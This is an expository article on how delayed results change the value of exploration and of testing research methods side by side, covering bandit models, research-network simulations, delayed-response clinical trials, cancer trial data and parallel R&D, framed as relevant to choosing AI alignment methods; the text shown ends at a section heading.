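# Delayed results and the value of early diversity in research: bandit models, research networks and AI alignment

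## The bandit problem, research communities and delayed results

Researchers often have to choose between methods long before they learn which of them works. A hospital team picks a treatment to develop, or a chemistry group picks a family of compounds, years before the evidence that would have settled the choice arrives. Two fields study such choices. Bandit theory, which belongs to statistics and machine learning, studies a decision maker who can learn about an option only by trying it. Network epistemology, a younger field with roots in economics and philosophy, studies communities whose members try options and share their results. The basic models in both fields assume that results arrive immediately. Dropping that assumption raises the practical question of whether a community should try many methods early on or only a few when results will be late.

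This question arises in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment methods compete for people and money now, but the real test of some of them will come only with AI systems that nobody has built yet. By the time those systems exist, there may be little time left to switch methods.

### One known method and one uncertain one

The bandit problem is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out at different rates. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), there is a fixed number of options, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round the gambler picks one arm and receives a payoff drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which never changes. The gambler sees only that payoff, not what the other arms would have paid.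 An investor who buys one stock, by contrast, can look up how all the others did. A doctor prescribing for a patient is in the gambler's position, and medical trials were a major original motive for studying the problem, in work that goes back to 1933.

The choices therefore determine the evidence. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) concludes that collecting informative data and earning high payoffs become competing goals. These goals are usually called exploration and exploitation. In *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki describe exploration as trying out each arm to find the best one, and exploitation as playing the arm that currently looks best.

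The smallest interesting case has two methods, one of known value and one of uncertain value. Suppose an old treatment is known to cure half of all patients, while a new one cures either 60% or 40%, and nobody knows which. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) uses an example of this form, with general probabilities in place of 60% and 40%. If a doctor believes with probability p that the new treatment is the better kind, its expected cure rate is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is above one half exactly when p is above one half. A doctor who thinks only of the next patient will therefore use the new treatment when p is above one half and the old one when p is below it. The doctor learns nothing from using the old treatment, because its cure rate is already known.

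Now let p be 0.45. The new treatment has an expected cure rate of 0.49, so giving it to the next patient means an expected loss of 0.01 of a cure. But the doctor also learns from the outcome. If the treatment works, the doctor's belief rises to about 0.55 by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), and using the new treatment then brings an expected gain of 0.01 of a cure for every later patient. If it fails, the doctor goes back to the old treatment and loses nothing further. Since the probability of success is 0.49, the trial brings an expected gain of about 0.005 of a cure for each later patient. That is less than the initial loss if only one patient is still to come, but with a hundred to come the total expected gain is about 0.5 of a cure, fifty times the loss.

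This is exploration: trying a method partly for what its result will teach. As a formula, a single exploratory trial pays when c < k × g, where c is what the trial is expected to lose, k is the number of later choices its result can still inform, and g is the expected improvement in each of them. (The formula leaves out the further experiments that a good first result might prompt, so it somewhat understates the value of exploring.)

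Regret is the usual yardstick for a whole sequence of choices. It is the payoff lost by not having used the best method from the start:

R(T) = T × M − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)]

Here T is the number of rounds, M is the true average payoff of the best method, and m(t) is the true average payoff of the method used in round t. If the new treatment is the good kind, and the doctor gives the old one to 30 of the first 100 patients, the regret is 30 × 0.1, or three cures. The doctor cannot calculate this at the time because it depends on the averages that are in doubt. Each exploratory round spent on a worse method adds that method's shortfall to the regret. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that exploring too little can add even more regret if the learner then settles on the wrong method.

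How far ahead the decision maker looks also has to enter the model, and there are two standard ways of doing it. One is discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight. The quantity to maximise is then

r(1) + δ r(2) + δ² r(3) + …

where r(t) is the payoff in round t and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.99, a payoff a hundred rounds away counts for a little over a third of one today. Discounting can express impatience, but it can equally express a steady risk, here 1% per round, that the whole problem ends or ceases to matter.

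The other way is to set a deadline, which bandit theory calls the horizon. Every payoff up to round T counts in full and later ones count for nothing, so the sum is r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T). The number of trials needed to tell two methods apart grows with one over the square of the gap between them, so a gap of 0.1 requires on the order of a hundred trials and a gap of 0.01 on the order of ten thousand. If the deadline falls far short of that, there is not enough time to identify the better method.

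In much research, the payoffs along the way hardly matter compared with the method researchers have at the deadline. A chemist who tests a useless compound in a dish, for example, has harmed no patient. Bandit theorists treat this variant of the problem separately and call it best-arm identification. Exploring then mostly uses time and money that could have gone to another experiment.

### A community of researchers

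In science, many people work on the same problem and read each other's results, so a single doctor is a poor model of it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Zollman used a model that Bala and Goyal had built to study how people learn from their neighbours, and treated its agents as scientists.

Each scientist faces the same choice as the doctor above. One method has the same expected payoff in every state of the world. The other is better in one state and worse in the other, and the scientists know its expected payoff in each state but not which state they are in. They start with different beliefs, which Zollman's simulations draw at random. In every period, each scientist uses the method that looks best for that period alone, observes her own outcome and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

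The network of links determines whose results each scientist sees. Zollman compares three main shapes. In a cycle, the scientists are arranged in a ring and each sees only the results of the two on either side. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also linked to all the rest. Bala and Goyal call people whom everyone observes the "royal family".

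These scientists are unusual in two ways that matter for questions about delay. First, they never explore on purpose. A scientist whose belief in the new method falls below one half drops it, however much another trial might teach her or her colleagues. The community tries the uncertain method only because some members happen to be optimists, so its variety of practice comes from differences in belief, not from planning. Second, the scientists learn less from each other than they could. If a colleague keeps using a new treatment after a visibly poor result, she may have heard good news from elsewhere, but the agents in the model ignore that clue and count only the outcomes they see. Bala and Goyal made both simplifications deliberately, because fully rational agents would have to guess at each other's hidden information and experiment strategically. That would turn the model into a game that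 is very hard to analyze and obscure the effect of the network itself.

Zollman's opening illustration has four medical researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The first two work on the old treatment and the last two on the new. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments on it go slightly badly, each giving a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds. After her own result alone, the most optimistic researcher would drop from 0.66 to about 0.56 and continue with the new treatment. Once she also hears her colleague's result, she drops to 0.46, and all four researchers then work on the old treatment. They get no more evidence about the new one, because only people who use it can produce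 any. One contrived case cannot show how often this happens, so Zollman went on to run simulations. In these, sparser communication made communities slower but more often right.

### Results that do not exist and results that have not arrived

In both basic models, results arrive immediately. Slivkins's gambler pulls the lever and sees the payoff in the same round, and Bala and Goyal's agents see their own and their neighbours' outcomes before they choose again. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) uses a more general model, in which the result of a choice made at step t arrives τ steps later. The ordinary problem is the special case where τ = 0.

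Their examples include two kinds of delay. A website that shows an advertisement must wait to learn whether the visitor clicks, and until then the result does not exist. The record of the click may then sit in a batch, so the result exists but has not reached the program that chooses the advertisements.

The *outcome lag* is the time between trying a method and its result becoming available to anyone. If a surgeon judges an operation by survival after five years, the outcome lag is five years for her and for everyone else. The *communication lag* is the time between one researcher seeing a result and others learning of it. If a chemist finishes her measurements in March and publishes them the following January, the communication lag is ten months.

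Faster publication or freely posted drafts can shorten the chemist's lag, but the surgeon's colleagues must wait five years to learn who survives, however openly results are shared. An outcome lag also affects a researcher working alone, whereas a communication lag requires at least two people. When both are present they add up, so a colleague's result reaches you later than your own would.

In Zollman's networks, agents without a link never see each other's outcomes, and neighbours do not pass results on. A result can affect a distant agent only by changing what the agents in between choose to try. A missing link is therefore not strictly the same as a very long communication lag, and findings about sparse networks do not automatically apply to a model in which everyone eventually hears every result.

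### Counting the lag in decisions

The effect of a one-year lag on a researcher depends on how much she has to decide while she waits. If a laboratory starts 1,000 trials a year, then after the first year it always chooses its next trial with 1,000 results pending. A field that runs one large trial every two years has the same lag, but it gets each result before it has to choose the next trial, so for practical purposes it has no delay.

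This is why Joulani and colleagues measure delay in steps, where each step is one decision, and track how many results are pending at each decision. If every result takes exactly τ steps, the number of pending results climbs from zero to τ and stays there. If waiting times vary, a recent trial's result can also arrive before an older one's. At a steady pace, the number of pending results equals the lag in years multiplied by the number of trials started per year. Starting trials more often therefore increases the delay in steps, even if each experiment takes just as long.

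The lag in calendar time still matters because of the deadline. A result is useful only if it arrives while there is still a decision it could change, which in steps means that t + τ must be less than T. Dividing the time left by the lag gives roughly the number of feedback rounds, in which researchers start trials, see the results and choose again. A one-year lag allows about ten rounds if the deadline is ten years away, but only one if it is eighteen months away, even if the laboratory runs its 1,000 trials a year throughout.

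### What "more diversity" can mean

People who say that a field needs more diversity in its research may have any of three things in mind, and the models measure them differently. (None of them is demographic diversity. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, sets that apart from diversity of opinion and behaviour, and calls the relation between the two complicated.)

They may want more experiments in total. A field that runs 200 exploratory trials instead of 100 explores more, even if all 200 test the same new method.

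Research communities may want more methods tested at once. A laboratory with 100 trials could use them all on one method or give 25 to each of four. If it tests four, it could test them one after another over four years or all together in the first year. Both schedules cover the same methods with the same number of trials, but they differ in early diversity, the number of different methods under trial before the first decisive results arrive. Early diversity is one when the methods are tested one after another and four when they are tested together.

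Or they may want more methods kept in use. The question then is whether a few people carry on with the other methods, and for how long, once some evidence has come in and one method looks better than the rest. Philosophers of science call this variety transient diversity when it lasts long enough for the community to find the best method and then gives way to agreement.

A delay can push these quantities in different directions, so "delay favours diversity" can be true of one and false of another in the same laboratory. If results come late, each has fewer remaining decisions to improve, which is a reason to run fewer experiments. Late results also make it slow to test methods one after another, which is a reason to test more of them side by side. While results are pending, methods may also stay in use simply because nobody has grounds to drop them yet, whether or not anyone wanted the variety.

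## How a delay changes what one experiment is worth

A researcher commits resources to a trial when it starts but benefits only when the result arrives. The longer the wait, the more confident she must be in the method for the trial to be worth starting, because later rewards may count for less and because a deadline may leave little time to use a late result. Both reasons apply even to a single decision maker with one uncertain method.

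### The threshold belief

Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a funder who backs an uncertain method and always has to wait Δ years for the results. A unit of funding costs α when the funder spends it. If the method works, that unit produces a success at rate λ, and a success pays 1. If the method does not work, no amount of money will produce a success. The funder discounts at a rate r per year, so a payoff of 1 after Δ years is worth e^(−rΔ) today. (With r at 0.1, a payoff loses a little under a tenth of its value for each year of waiting.)

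A funder who believes with probability p that the method works can therefore expect a unit of funding to bring in, net of its cost,

−α + λ p e^(−rΔ)

This is positive when p is above

p* = (α/λ) e^(rΔ)

which is the threshold belief, the lowest probability of success at which the method is still worth trying.

Suppose α/λ is 0.2, so a working method yields on average one success for every 0.2 spent on it. With no lag, the funder should back any method that has more than a 20% chance of working. At r = 0.1, a lag of five years raises this threshold to 0.33, and a lag of ten years raises it to 0.54. Beyond about 16 years the threshold passes 1, and the funder should turn down even a method that is certain to work, because 0.2 today is worth more than 1 at the end of the wait. Klein and colleagues cite a median of 7.3 years between a drug's first trial in humans and its approval for sale, and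 a lag of that length puts the threshold at about 0.42.

The doctor in the earlier example had reason to try a treatment that looked slightly worse than the old one, because what she learned from one patient helped her treat the next hundred. This funder has no such reason, because a success brings the whole payoff at once and ends the search, while a failure only lowers the funder's belief that the method works. Klein and colleagues show that even a funder who plans far ahead therefore never backs the method when that belief is below p*.

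The lag also reduces how much the funder will spend before giving up. If the method works, a total funding of K still fails to produce a success with probability e^(−λK). If it does not work, failure is certain. By Bayes' rule, fruitless funding of K therefore multiplies the odds on the method by e^(−λK), and the funder gives up when the odds have fallen to those at the threshold:

K = (1/λ) × ln(starting odds / threshold odds)

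A funder who starts with a belief of 0.7 has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With no lag, the threshold odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The ratio of the starting odds to the threshold odds is 9.33, and its natural logarithm is 2.23. The same calculation for the longer lags gives the table below. Its last column is e^(−λK), the chance that the funder gives up on a method that works.

| Outcome lag | Threshold belief | Total investment, in units of 1/λ | Chance of missing a working method |
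|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 2.23 | 11% |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 1.56 | 21% |
| 10 years | 0.54 | 0.67 | 51% |

With a lag of ten years, a funder who is moderately optimistic at first gives up on good methods about half the time. If the lag is longer than 12.5 years, the same funder never starts.

These numbers depend heavily on the discount rate, because the formula depends on r and Δ only through their product. With r at 0.02, the threshold at ten years would be 0.24, and no experiment would be worth funding once the lag reached about 80 years. Space missions often take more than two decades to produce results. At these costs, a funder with r at 0.1 would never fund a mission that slow, whereas a funder with r at 0.02 would need a belief of only 0.30.

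The source of r therefore matters. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) add a third source to impatience and risk, a changing benchmark such as a growing economy. They consider risk the most important of the three, and a yearly risk of about 10% would justify an r near 0.1. But they point out that death rates alone would explain discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as those observed in people and animals, so a high r needs further justification.

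Researchers seldom know exactly how long results will take. When Klein and colleagues let the delay vary at random, the average of e^(−rΔ) replaces e^(−rΔ) in the formula. An uncertain delay is then slightly better than a certain one of the same average length, because a result that comes early gains more value than an equally late one loses. If results take five or fifteen years with equal probability, the threshold is 0.48, compared with 0.54 if they always take ten years.

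### When a deadline cuts off the benefit

A deadline can make a late result worthless to even the most patient researcher. Suppose that she does not discount at all. A trial costs 1 and has a 20% chance of finding an improvement, which is then worth 1 for every year in which people can use it. If the deadline is T years away and the result arrives after d years, people can use the improvement for T − d years. The trial pays when

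0.2 × (T − d) > 1

With T at 10, the experiment is worth running only if d is below 5. A result that takes three years has an expected value of 1.4, and one that takes seven years has an expected value of 0.6. The limit on d follows from the earlier rule for exploratory trials, c < k × g, where k is the number of years left after the result arrives.

The same reasoning gives a threshold belief of 1/(T − d). With T = 10, the threshold is 0.10 for an immediate result, 0.20 after five years, 0.50 after eight and 1 after nine. It rises slowly at first and then steeply, because each year of delay removes the same amount of value, which is a growing share of what is left. Discounting removes the same fraction each year, so some value always remains and a large enough prize can make up for any delay, whereas no prize can make up for a result that arrives after the deadline.

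*Planned Restlessness* (Guha, 2026) studies an exception, which arises only when there is more than one deadline. Its model is a series of episodes, each with its own deadline, and in each episode the quality of the methods is drawn afresh from the same unknown distribution. A result that arrives too late for one episode can therefore still help the researcher predict how good the methods will be in the next. A company that sets prices for new products every season is in roughly this position. If it plans each season separately, it may never run the slow trials that would help in later seasons. Guha gives examples in which the resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

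### Results already on the way

So far we have assumed that the researcher has no trials under way when she decides. If she does, a new trial is worth only what it adds to the results she is already waiting for.

Eick (1985), in *Two-armed Bandits with Delayed Responses*, worked this out for clinical trials, where a doctor cannot wait to learn how long the first patient lives before treating the second. One patient arrives in each period. The doctor gives either an old treatment, whose average survival time she knows, or a new one, on which a patient has an unknown chance θ of surviving each further period. She wants to maximize the patients' total expected survival time.

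Each time the doctor has to decide, she knows which earlier patients on the new treatment have died and which are still alive. Eick calls the living ones the "information bank", which doesn't include patients on the old treatment. In every period, the doctor learns something about θ from whether each patient in the bank survives or dies, without giving the new treatment to anyone else.

When results are immediate and the old treatment's effects are known, the best policy is usually to use the new treatment first, if at all, and switch to the old one for good after enough bad results. The doctor learns nothing from using the old treatment, so she never gains a new reason to switch back. Bandit theorists call this a stopping problem, because she only has to decide when to stop using the new treatment. Eick (1988) writes in *The Two-Armed Bandit with Delayed Responses* that delays "completely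 change the character" of the best strategies. With delays, the doctor can keep learning while she uses the old treatment, because she is still finding out how long patients who already received the new treatment survive. The best policy may therefore be to pause the new treatment, wait for those results and return to it if they are good.

A small case in Eick's model shows how this happens. Suppose only two more patients will arrive, and patients on the old treatment survive 1.2 periods on average. The doctor's belief about θ comes from Eick's worked example. She thinks low values are more likely than high ones, and she expects a patient on the new treatment to survive one period on average.

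If the bank is empty, the first patient loses an expected 0.2 of a period by getting the new treatment. She has a one in three chance of surviving the first period. If she survives it, the doctor's estimate for the new treatment rises to two periods, and the doctor gives it to the second patient, for an expected gain of 0.8. If she dies, the second patient gets the old treatment and nothing further is lost. The information is therefore worth a third of 0.8, or about 0.27 of a period. This is more than the 0.2 lost, so the doctor should try the new treatment.

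Suppose that one earlier patient on the new treatment is still alive and that everything else, including the doctor's belief, is the same. The doctor will learn whether this patient survives the next period whatever she does, so she gets information worth 0.27 even if she gives the next patient the old treatment. Giving the next patient the new treatment would add a second outcome, but would raise the value of the information only to 0.30. The extra 0.03 is less than the 0.2 she would lose by using the new treatment on that patient. She should therefore give the next patient the old treatment, then give the last patient the new one if the earlier patient survives.

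A companion report, *Strategies for the Two-Armed Bandit Problem With Delayed Responses* (Eick, 1985), proved that this way of counting holds in general. The advantage of using the new treatment now is the immediate difference in expected survival plus the value of having one more patient whose result will arrive later. Results already pending reduce the second part but need not eliminate it. With a hundred patients still to come, the information would be worth far more than in the small case, and the doctor might well accept lower expected survival for several more patients in order to learn from their results.

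With very many patients in the bank, though, that part does vanish. By the next period the doctor will know θ almost exactly from the share who survive, and one more patient can add next to nothing. Eick proved that in that case she should give the next patient whichever treatment looks better now. That may still be the new one, but she no longer has a reason to use it when it looks worse.

The value of an extra trial does not fall steadily as the number of pending patients grows. In the small case, a third pending patient would be worth slightly more than the second (0.04 compared with 0.03), because two survivors out of three would justify the new treatment while one out of two would not. Eick reports examples in which the new treatment is the right choice for every even number of pending patients, up to some large limit, and the wrong choice for every odd number. A rule of thumb such as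 "explore less when more is pending" therefore holds in the limit of many pending patients, but not for each patient added.

Once no results are pending, the best policy is again a simple stopping policy. Wang and Bickis (2003) found such a policy in *One-armed bandit models with continuous and delayed responses* for the case where all observations on the unknown treatment are complete. While results are pending, the best policy can be hard to compute. Guha points out that delayed results make the problem a restless bandit, in which an option can change while nobody is using it, and that nobody knows an efficient way to solve restless bandits in general. Delayed results are a more orderly case because the changes come only from the researcher's own earlier trials, on a schedule that Guha assumes the researcher knows.

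The funder in the first model has another reason to hold back while trials are running, because only the first success pays. Suppose that the funder started with a belief of 0.7, has spent 1/λ and has seen no results yet. The chance that a success is already on its way is 0.7 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 44%, and in that case any further money buys nothing. With no lag, the best plan is to spend at the full rate until the belief reaches p* and then stop. With any positive lag, Klein and colleagues prove that the best spending comes in waves: it falls while many results are pending and rises again once they have come in without a success. The waves change only the timing. If nothing ever succeeds, the total is still the one in the table. (Klein and colleagues built the model mainly to study races between investors, who also have to worry about their rivals' pending trials.)

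In both models, every pending trial concerns the same uncertain method. A doctor with many pending results for one drug still knows nothing about an unrelated drug that nobody has tried. Pending results can therefore replace further trials of the same method, but they are no reason to put off trying a different one.

### Slow trials of cancer drugs

If real funders behave like the ones in these models, they should run fewer trials where results are slow. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for this effect in cancer research. US regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials have to last longer when patients are already expected to live a long time. Two trials of prostate cancer treatments were published in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread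 through the body, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an eighteen-year trial in patients with early, localized cancer.

For a drug company, the patent acts as a deadline. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies almost always file before clinical trials begin, so each year of trials leaves one year less of protected sales. Without discounting, a company's expected years of monopoly are the chance of success multiplied by 20 − d, which matches T − d in the earlier example. A three-year trial leaves 17 years and an eighteen-year trial leaves two, although a 1984 law gives some companies back part of the lost time, up to five years. The full formula used by Budish and colleagues also discounts those years and includes an extra factor for corporate short-termism, because managers may discount the future more steeply than society should.

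"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" sorts patients into 201 groups by the type of cancer and how far it had spread, then compares each group's five-year survival rate with the number of trials its patients could join between 1973 and 2011. About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer survived for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials enrolled such patients. For localized cancer, the survival rate was about 70%, and there were just over 6,000 trials. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer, where the benefit takes even longer to show. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost did not weaken the relationship. The counts measure how much funders explored, but not how many different drugs they tried.

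Delay is only one possible explanation. Demand for new drugs may be weaker where patients live longer, or early cancers may offer fewer scientific opportunities. Even if delay is the cause, companies may be doing nothing wrong, because society also gains less from a slow project.

Budish and colleagues tested the first two explanations, weak demand and a lack of scientific openings, by looking at leukemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, regulators accept surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival, so trials can be short even if patients live long. If either explanation accounted for the main pattern, blood cancers should show it too, but among them, groups with higher survival had no fewer trials. Overall, blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. If this were only because they are easier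 to study, the deadliest blood cancers should also have had extra trials, but they had about as many as other deadly cancers.

This is fairly strong evidence that delay itself matters, though the comparison is imperfect. Surrogate endpoints supported 92% of the drug approvals for blood cancers in the sample, but they also supported 53% of those for other cancers. A scientific advantage limited to the milder blood cancers would produce the same pattern.

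Budish and colleagues compared privately and publicly funded trials to examine whether companies react more strongly to delay than society should. For each 10-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of privately funded ones fell by a further 4.4%. Of the roughly 120 trials that ran for more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. So both kinds of funder support fewer trials where results are slow, and the drop is larger for companies. But public funding is an imperfect standard, because agencies may deliberately fill the gaps that companies leave, and many public trials test new uses of existing drugs and so depend on what companies have already developed. The data also can't separate the effect of patents from that of short-termism.

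The later paper *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports data that seem to contradict these results. It found that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, several of which have high survival rates. But these cancers are also very common, and a ranking by organ doesn't separate the length of trials from the size of the market, whereas Budish and colleagues adjusted for market size.

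From the comparison with blood cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate that an additional year of lag reduces research investment by 7 to 23%. They also estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer lags. Valued at $100,000 each, those years are worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. This figure is the total benefit of faster trials, which is larger than the harm from companies' excess caution because faster trials would help even if every funder already made the best possible choices.

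Trials can be made faster by using surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the final outcome. All six drugs that US regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended either on a surrogate or on publicly funded trials. But a surrogate helps only if it tracks the outcome that matters. Although blood levels of a protein called prostate-specific antigen are correlated with the extent of prostate cancer, the protein does not make the cancer progress. A drug that lowers it may not help patients live longer, and finding out takes the long trial that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

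## Testing methods one at a time or side by side

A researcher who tests methods one after another can stop as soon as one works, which saves trials. But when results are slow, the deadline may come before the researcher has tested every method.

### Eight methods and six years

Suppose a laboratory has eight methods to try and six years until its deadline. Each method has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and a single test shows for certain whether it does. The laboratory needs one working method by the deadline, and a result that arrives on the last day still counts. All eight methods fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so no plan can succeed more than 83% of the time.

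If a test takes nine months, there is time for eight in a row, and testing one at a time reaches the full 83%. The laboratory always runs the first test, but it runs the second only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on. The average number of trials is therefore

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷ = 4.2

If a test takes three years, there is time for only two rounds. Testing one method at a time then covers only two methods and succeeds 36% of the time. The laboratory can get back to 83% by testing four methods at once and, if all four fail, testing the other four. The first four all fail with probability 0.41, so this plan takes an average of 4 + 0.41 × 4 = 5.6 trials. Testing all eight at once also succeeds 83% of the time, but it always takes eight trials.

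If a test takes five years, there is time for only one round. A laboratory that tests one method succeeds 20% of the time, and one that tests all eight succeeds 83% of the time. If a test takes seven years, no result arrives in time under either plan.

The table adds two cases. Its last column gives the lowest average number of trials among plans that can still test all eight methods.

| Length of a test | Feedback rounds | Success, one at a time | Success, side by side where needed | Advantage, in points | Average trials, side by side |
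|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 | 83% | 83% | 0 | 4.2 |
| 1 year | 6 | 74% | 83% | 9 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | 3 | 49% | 83% | 34 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 2 | 36% | 83% | 47 | 5.6 |
| 5 years | 1 | 20% | 83% | 63 | 8 |
| 7 years | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |

The advantage of parallel testing grows as results take longer to arrive, but disappears if they would arrive after the deadline. Early diversity should change in the same way. Before the first result arrives, the laboratory should be testing one method if tests take nine months, about four if they take three years, eight if they take five years, and none if they take seven.

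So far trials have cost nothing. Suppose now that a working method is worth V times the cost of a trial. A laboratory that tests one method at a time should keep testing until one works, through all eight if necessary, as long as 0.2 × V is more than 1, which means V is above 5. In a single round, the laboratory pays for every test before it sees any result, and an extra method helps only if all the others fail. The eighth method raises the chance of success by 0.2 × 0.8⁷, or about 4 percentage points, so it is worth including only if V is above 24.

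With V at 10, the best number of methods to test in a single round is four, which gives a 59% chance of success. If tests take five years instead of nine months, the same laboratory therefore tests four methods before the first result instead of one, but it is willing to try at most four in total instead of eight. *Simultaneous Search* analyzes such one-round choices in general, using the example of a student who pays for every college application but can attend only one college. There too, each additional application adds less than the one before.

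These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all eight rest on one shared idea, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, none of them works, and if it is right, each has a 40% chance of working. Each method taken alone still has a 20% chance, but testing all eight has only a 49% chance of finding one that works. The advantage of parallel testing falls from 47 percentage points to 17 with three-year tests, and from 63 to 29 with five-year tests.

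The laboratory must also have the staff to run eight tests at once. If it has only two teams and each test takes three years, it can test four methods, and its chance of success is 59%. In this example, a working method is also worth the same whether the laboratory finds it in the first year or the sixth, which is seldom true in practice.

### Paying for speed

When every month of delay causes some loss, testing methods side by side can be worthwhile even if there is plenty of time to test them one at a time. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this choice in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for parallel development is clearest when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

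*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
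|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two side by side | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three side by side | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because with a second the air force can often avoid having to finish a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three side by side is better than building two, but a fourth is not worth adding.

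Scherer added the plan in the last row, which Nelson did not consider. Under this plan, the air force builds one prototype, abandons it if the design is poor, and tries again, up to three times. This plan costs $10.4 million less than building three at once but takes about 19 months longer, so building three at once is the better of the two if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000.

Saving months was worth far more than that to the American atomic bomb programme. In 1942 it was backing five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it carried four of them into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later because the method had proved intractable.

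If there is time for several rounds, the researcher must also decide how many tests to put in each. Scherer describes a case in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. Scheduling more projects for later periods saves money because an earlier success often makes them unnecessary. Starting with fewer tests also helps with the eight methods with three-year tests, where testing three and then five takes 5.56 trials on average, compared with 5.64 for four and then four. This small difference suggests that the exact split matters little, and Scherer also found that modest departures from the best schedule add little to the cost.

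The methods so far have all been equally promising. If they differ in cost and in their chance of success, the order matters too. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a researcher who tests one method at a time and in the end uses only the best. The solution gives each untested method a reservation price, which is the value of a method already in hand at which the test would just break even. The researcher tests the method with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best method in hand is worth more than the reservation price of every method left. If a test costs c and has a probability p of finding something worth R, and otherwise finds nothing, the reservation price is

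z = R − c/p

Suppose a working method is worth 12. Method A costs 1 to test and has a 20% chance of working, and method B costs 3 and has a 50% chance. Their reservation prices are 7 and 6, so the researcher should start with A, even though B is more likely to work. Testing A first, and B only if A fails, has an expected value of 3.8, compared with 3.7 for the opposite order.

Now suppose tests are so slow that only one round fits before the deadline. Testing A alone is worth 1.4, testing B alone is worth 3, and testing both at once is worth 3.2. The researcher should run both tests together, but if she can run only one, she should choose B, even though Weitzman's rule puts it second. *Optimal Orderings for Parallel Project Selection* (Vishwanath, 1992) studies which projects to start first when several can run at once and each yields an unknown reward at an uncertain time.

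Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, put the cost of tests and the cost of waiting into one model. An engineer has N candidate designs, exactly one of which is right. Each test costs c, and each round of waiting costs w, however many tests the engineer runs in it. The best number of rounds is

½ + √(¼ + 2cN/w)

rounded down, but never less than one or more than N.

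With 50 equally likely designs, c at 1 and w at 10, the formula gives three rounds. The best plan tests 27 designs, then 17, then the last 6, stopping once the right one turns up. Its expected cost is about 51, compared with 60 for testing all 50 at once and about 280 for testing them one at a time, nearly all of it for waiting. If tests take twice as long, so that w is 20, the best plan has only two rounds, of 35 and 15. Once a round of waiting costs as much as testing every design, the best plan is to test them all at once.

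The rounds get smaller in this plan and larger in Scherer's, mainly because the two treat delay differently. Loch and colleagues penalize every extra round, so it is best to make the first one large and probably avoid the others. In Scherer's schedule, delay carries no penalty until the last period is over.

Cheaper tests favor trying many options at once, while faster tests favor trying them one at a time. Drug companies once made and tested perhaps five or ten compounds in a round. When new laboratory techniques made each compound far cheaper, they began testing hundreds or thousands at once. Car makers gained computer simulations that gave results almost immediately, which makes it practical to learn from one design before trying the next.

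This kind of learning is the main reason to test methods in sequence, but it can't happen in the eight-method example, where the failure of one method gives no information about the others. Scherer finds a stronger case for testing in sequence when completed projects improve the prospects of later ones. But teams working at the same time can also exchange ideas, which strengthens the case for testing side by side.

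The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues concluded that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, because the engineer learns less from each result and needs more rounds of waiting to be confident. The abstract of the published paper gives the opposite conclusion. Bandit theorists approach unreliable results differently, by studying how many rounds a researcher needs when each method takes many trials to judge.

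### How many feedback rounds are enough

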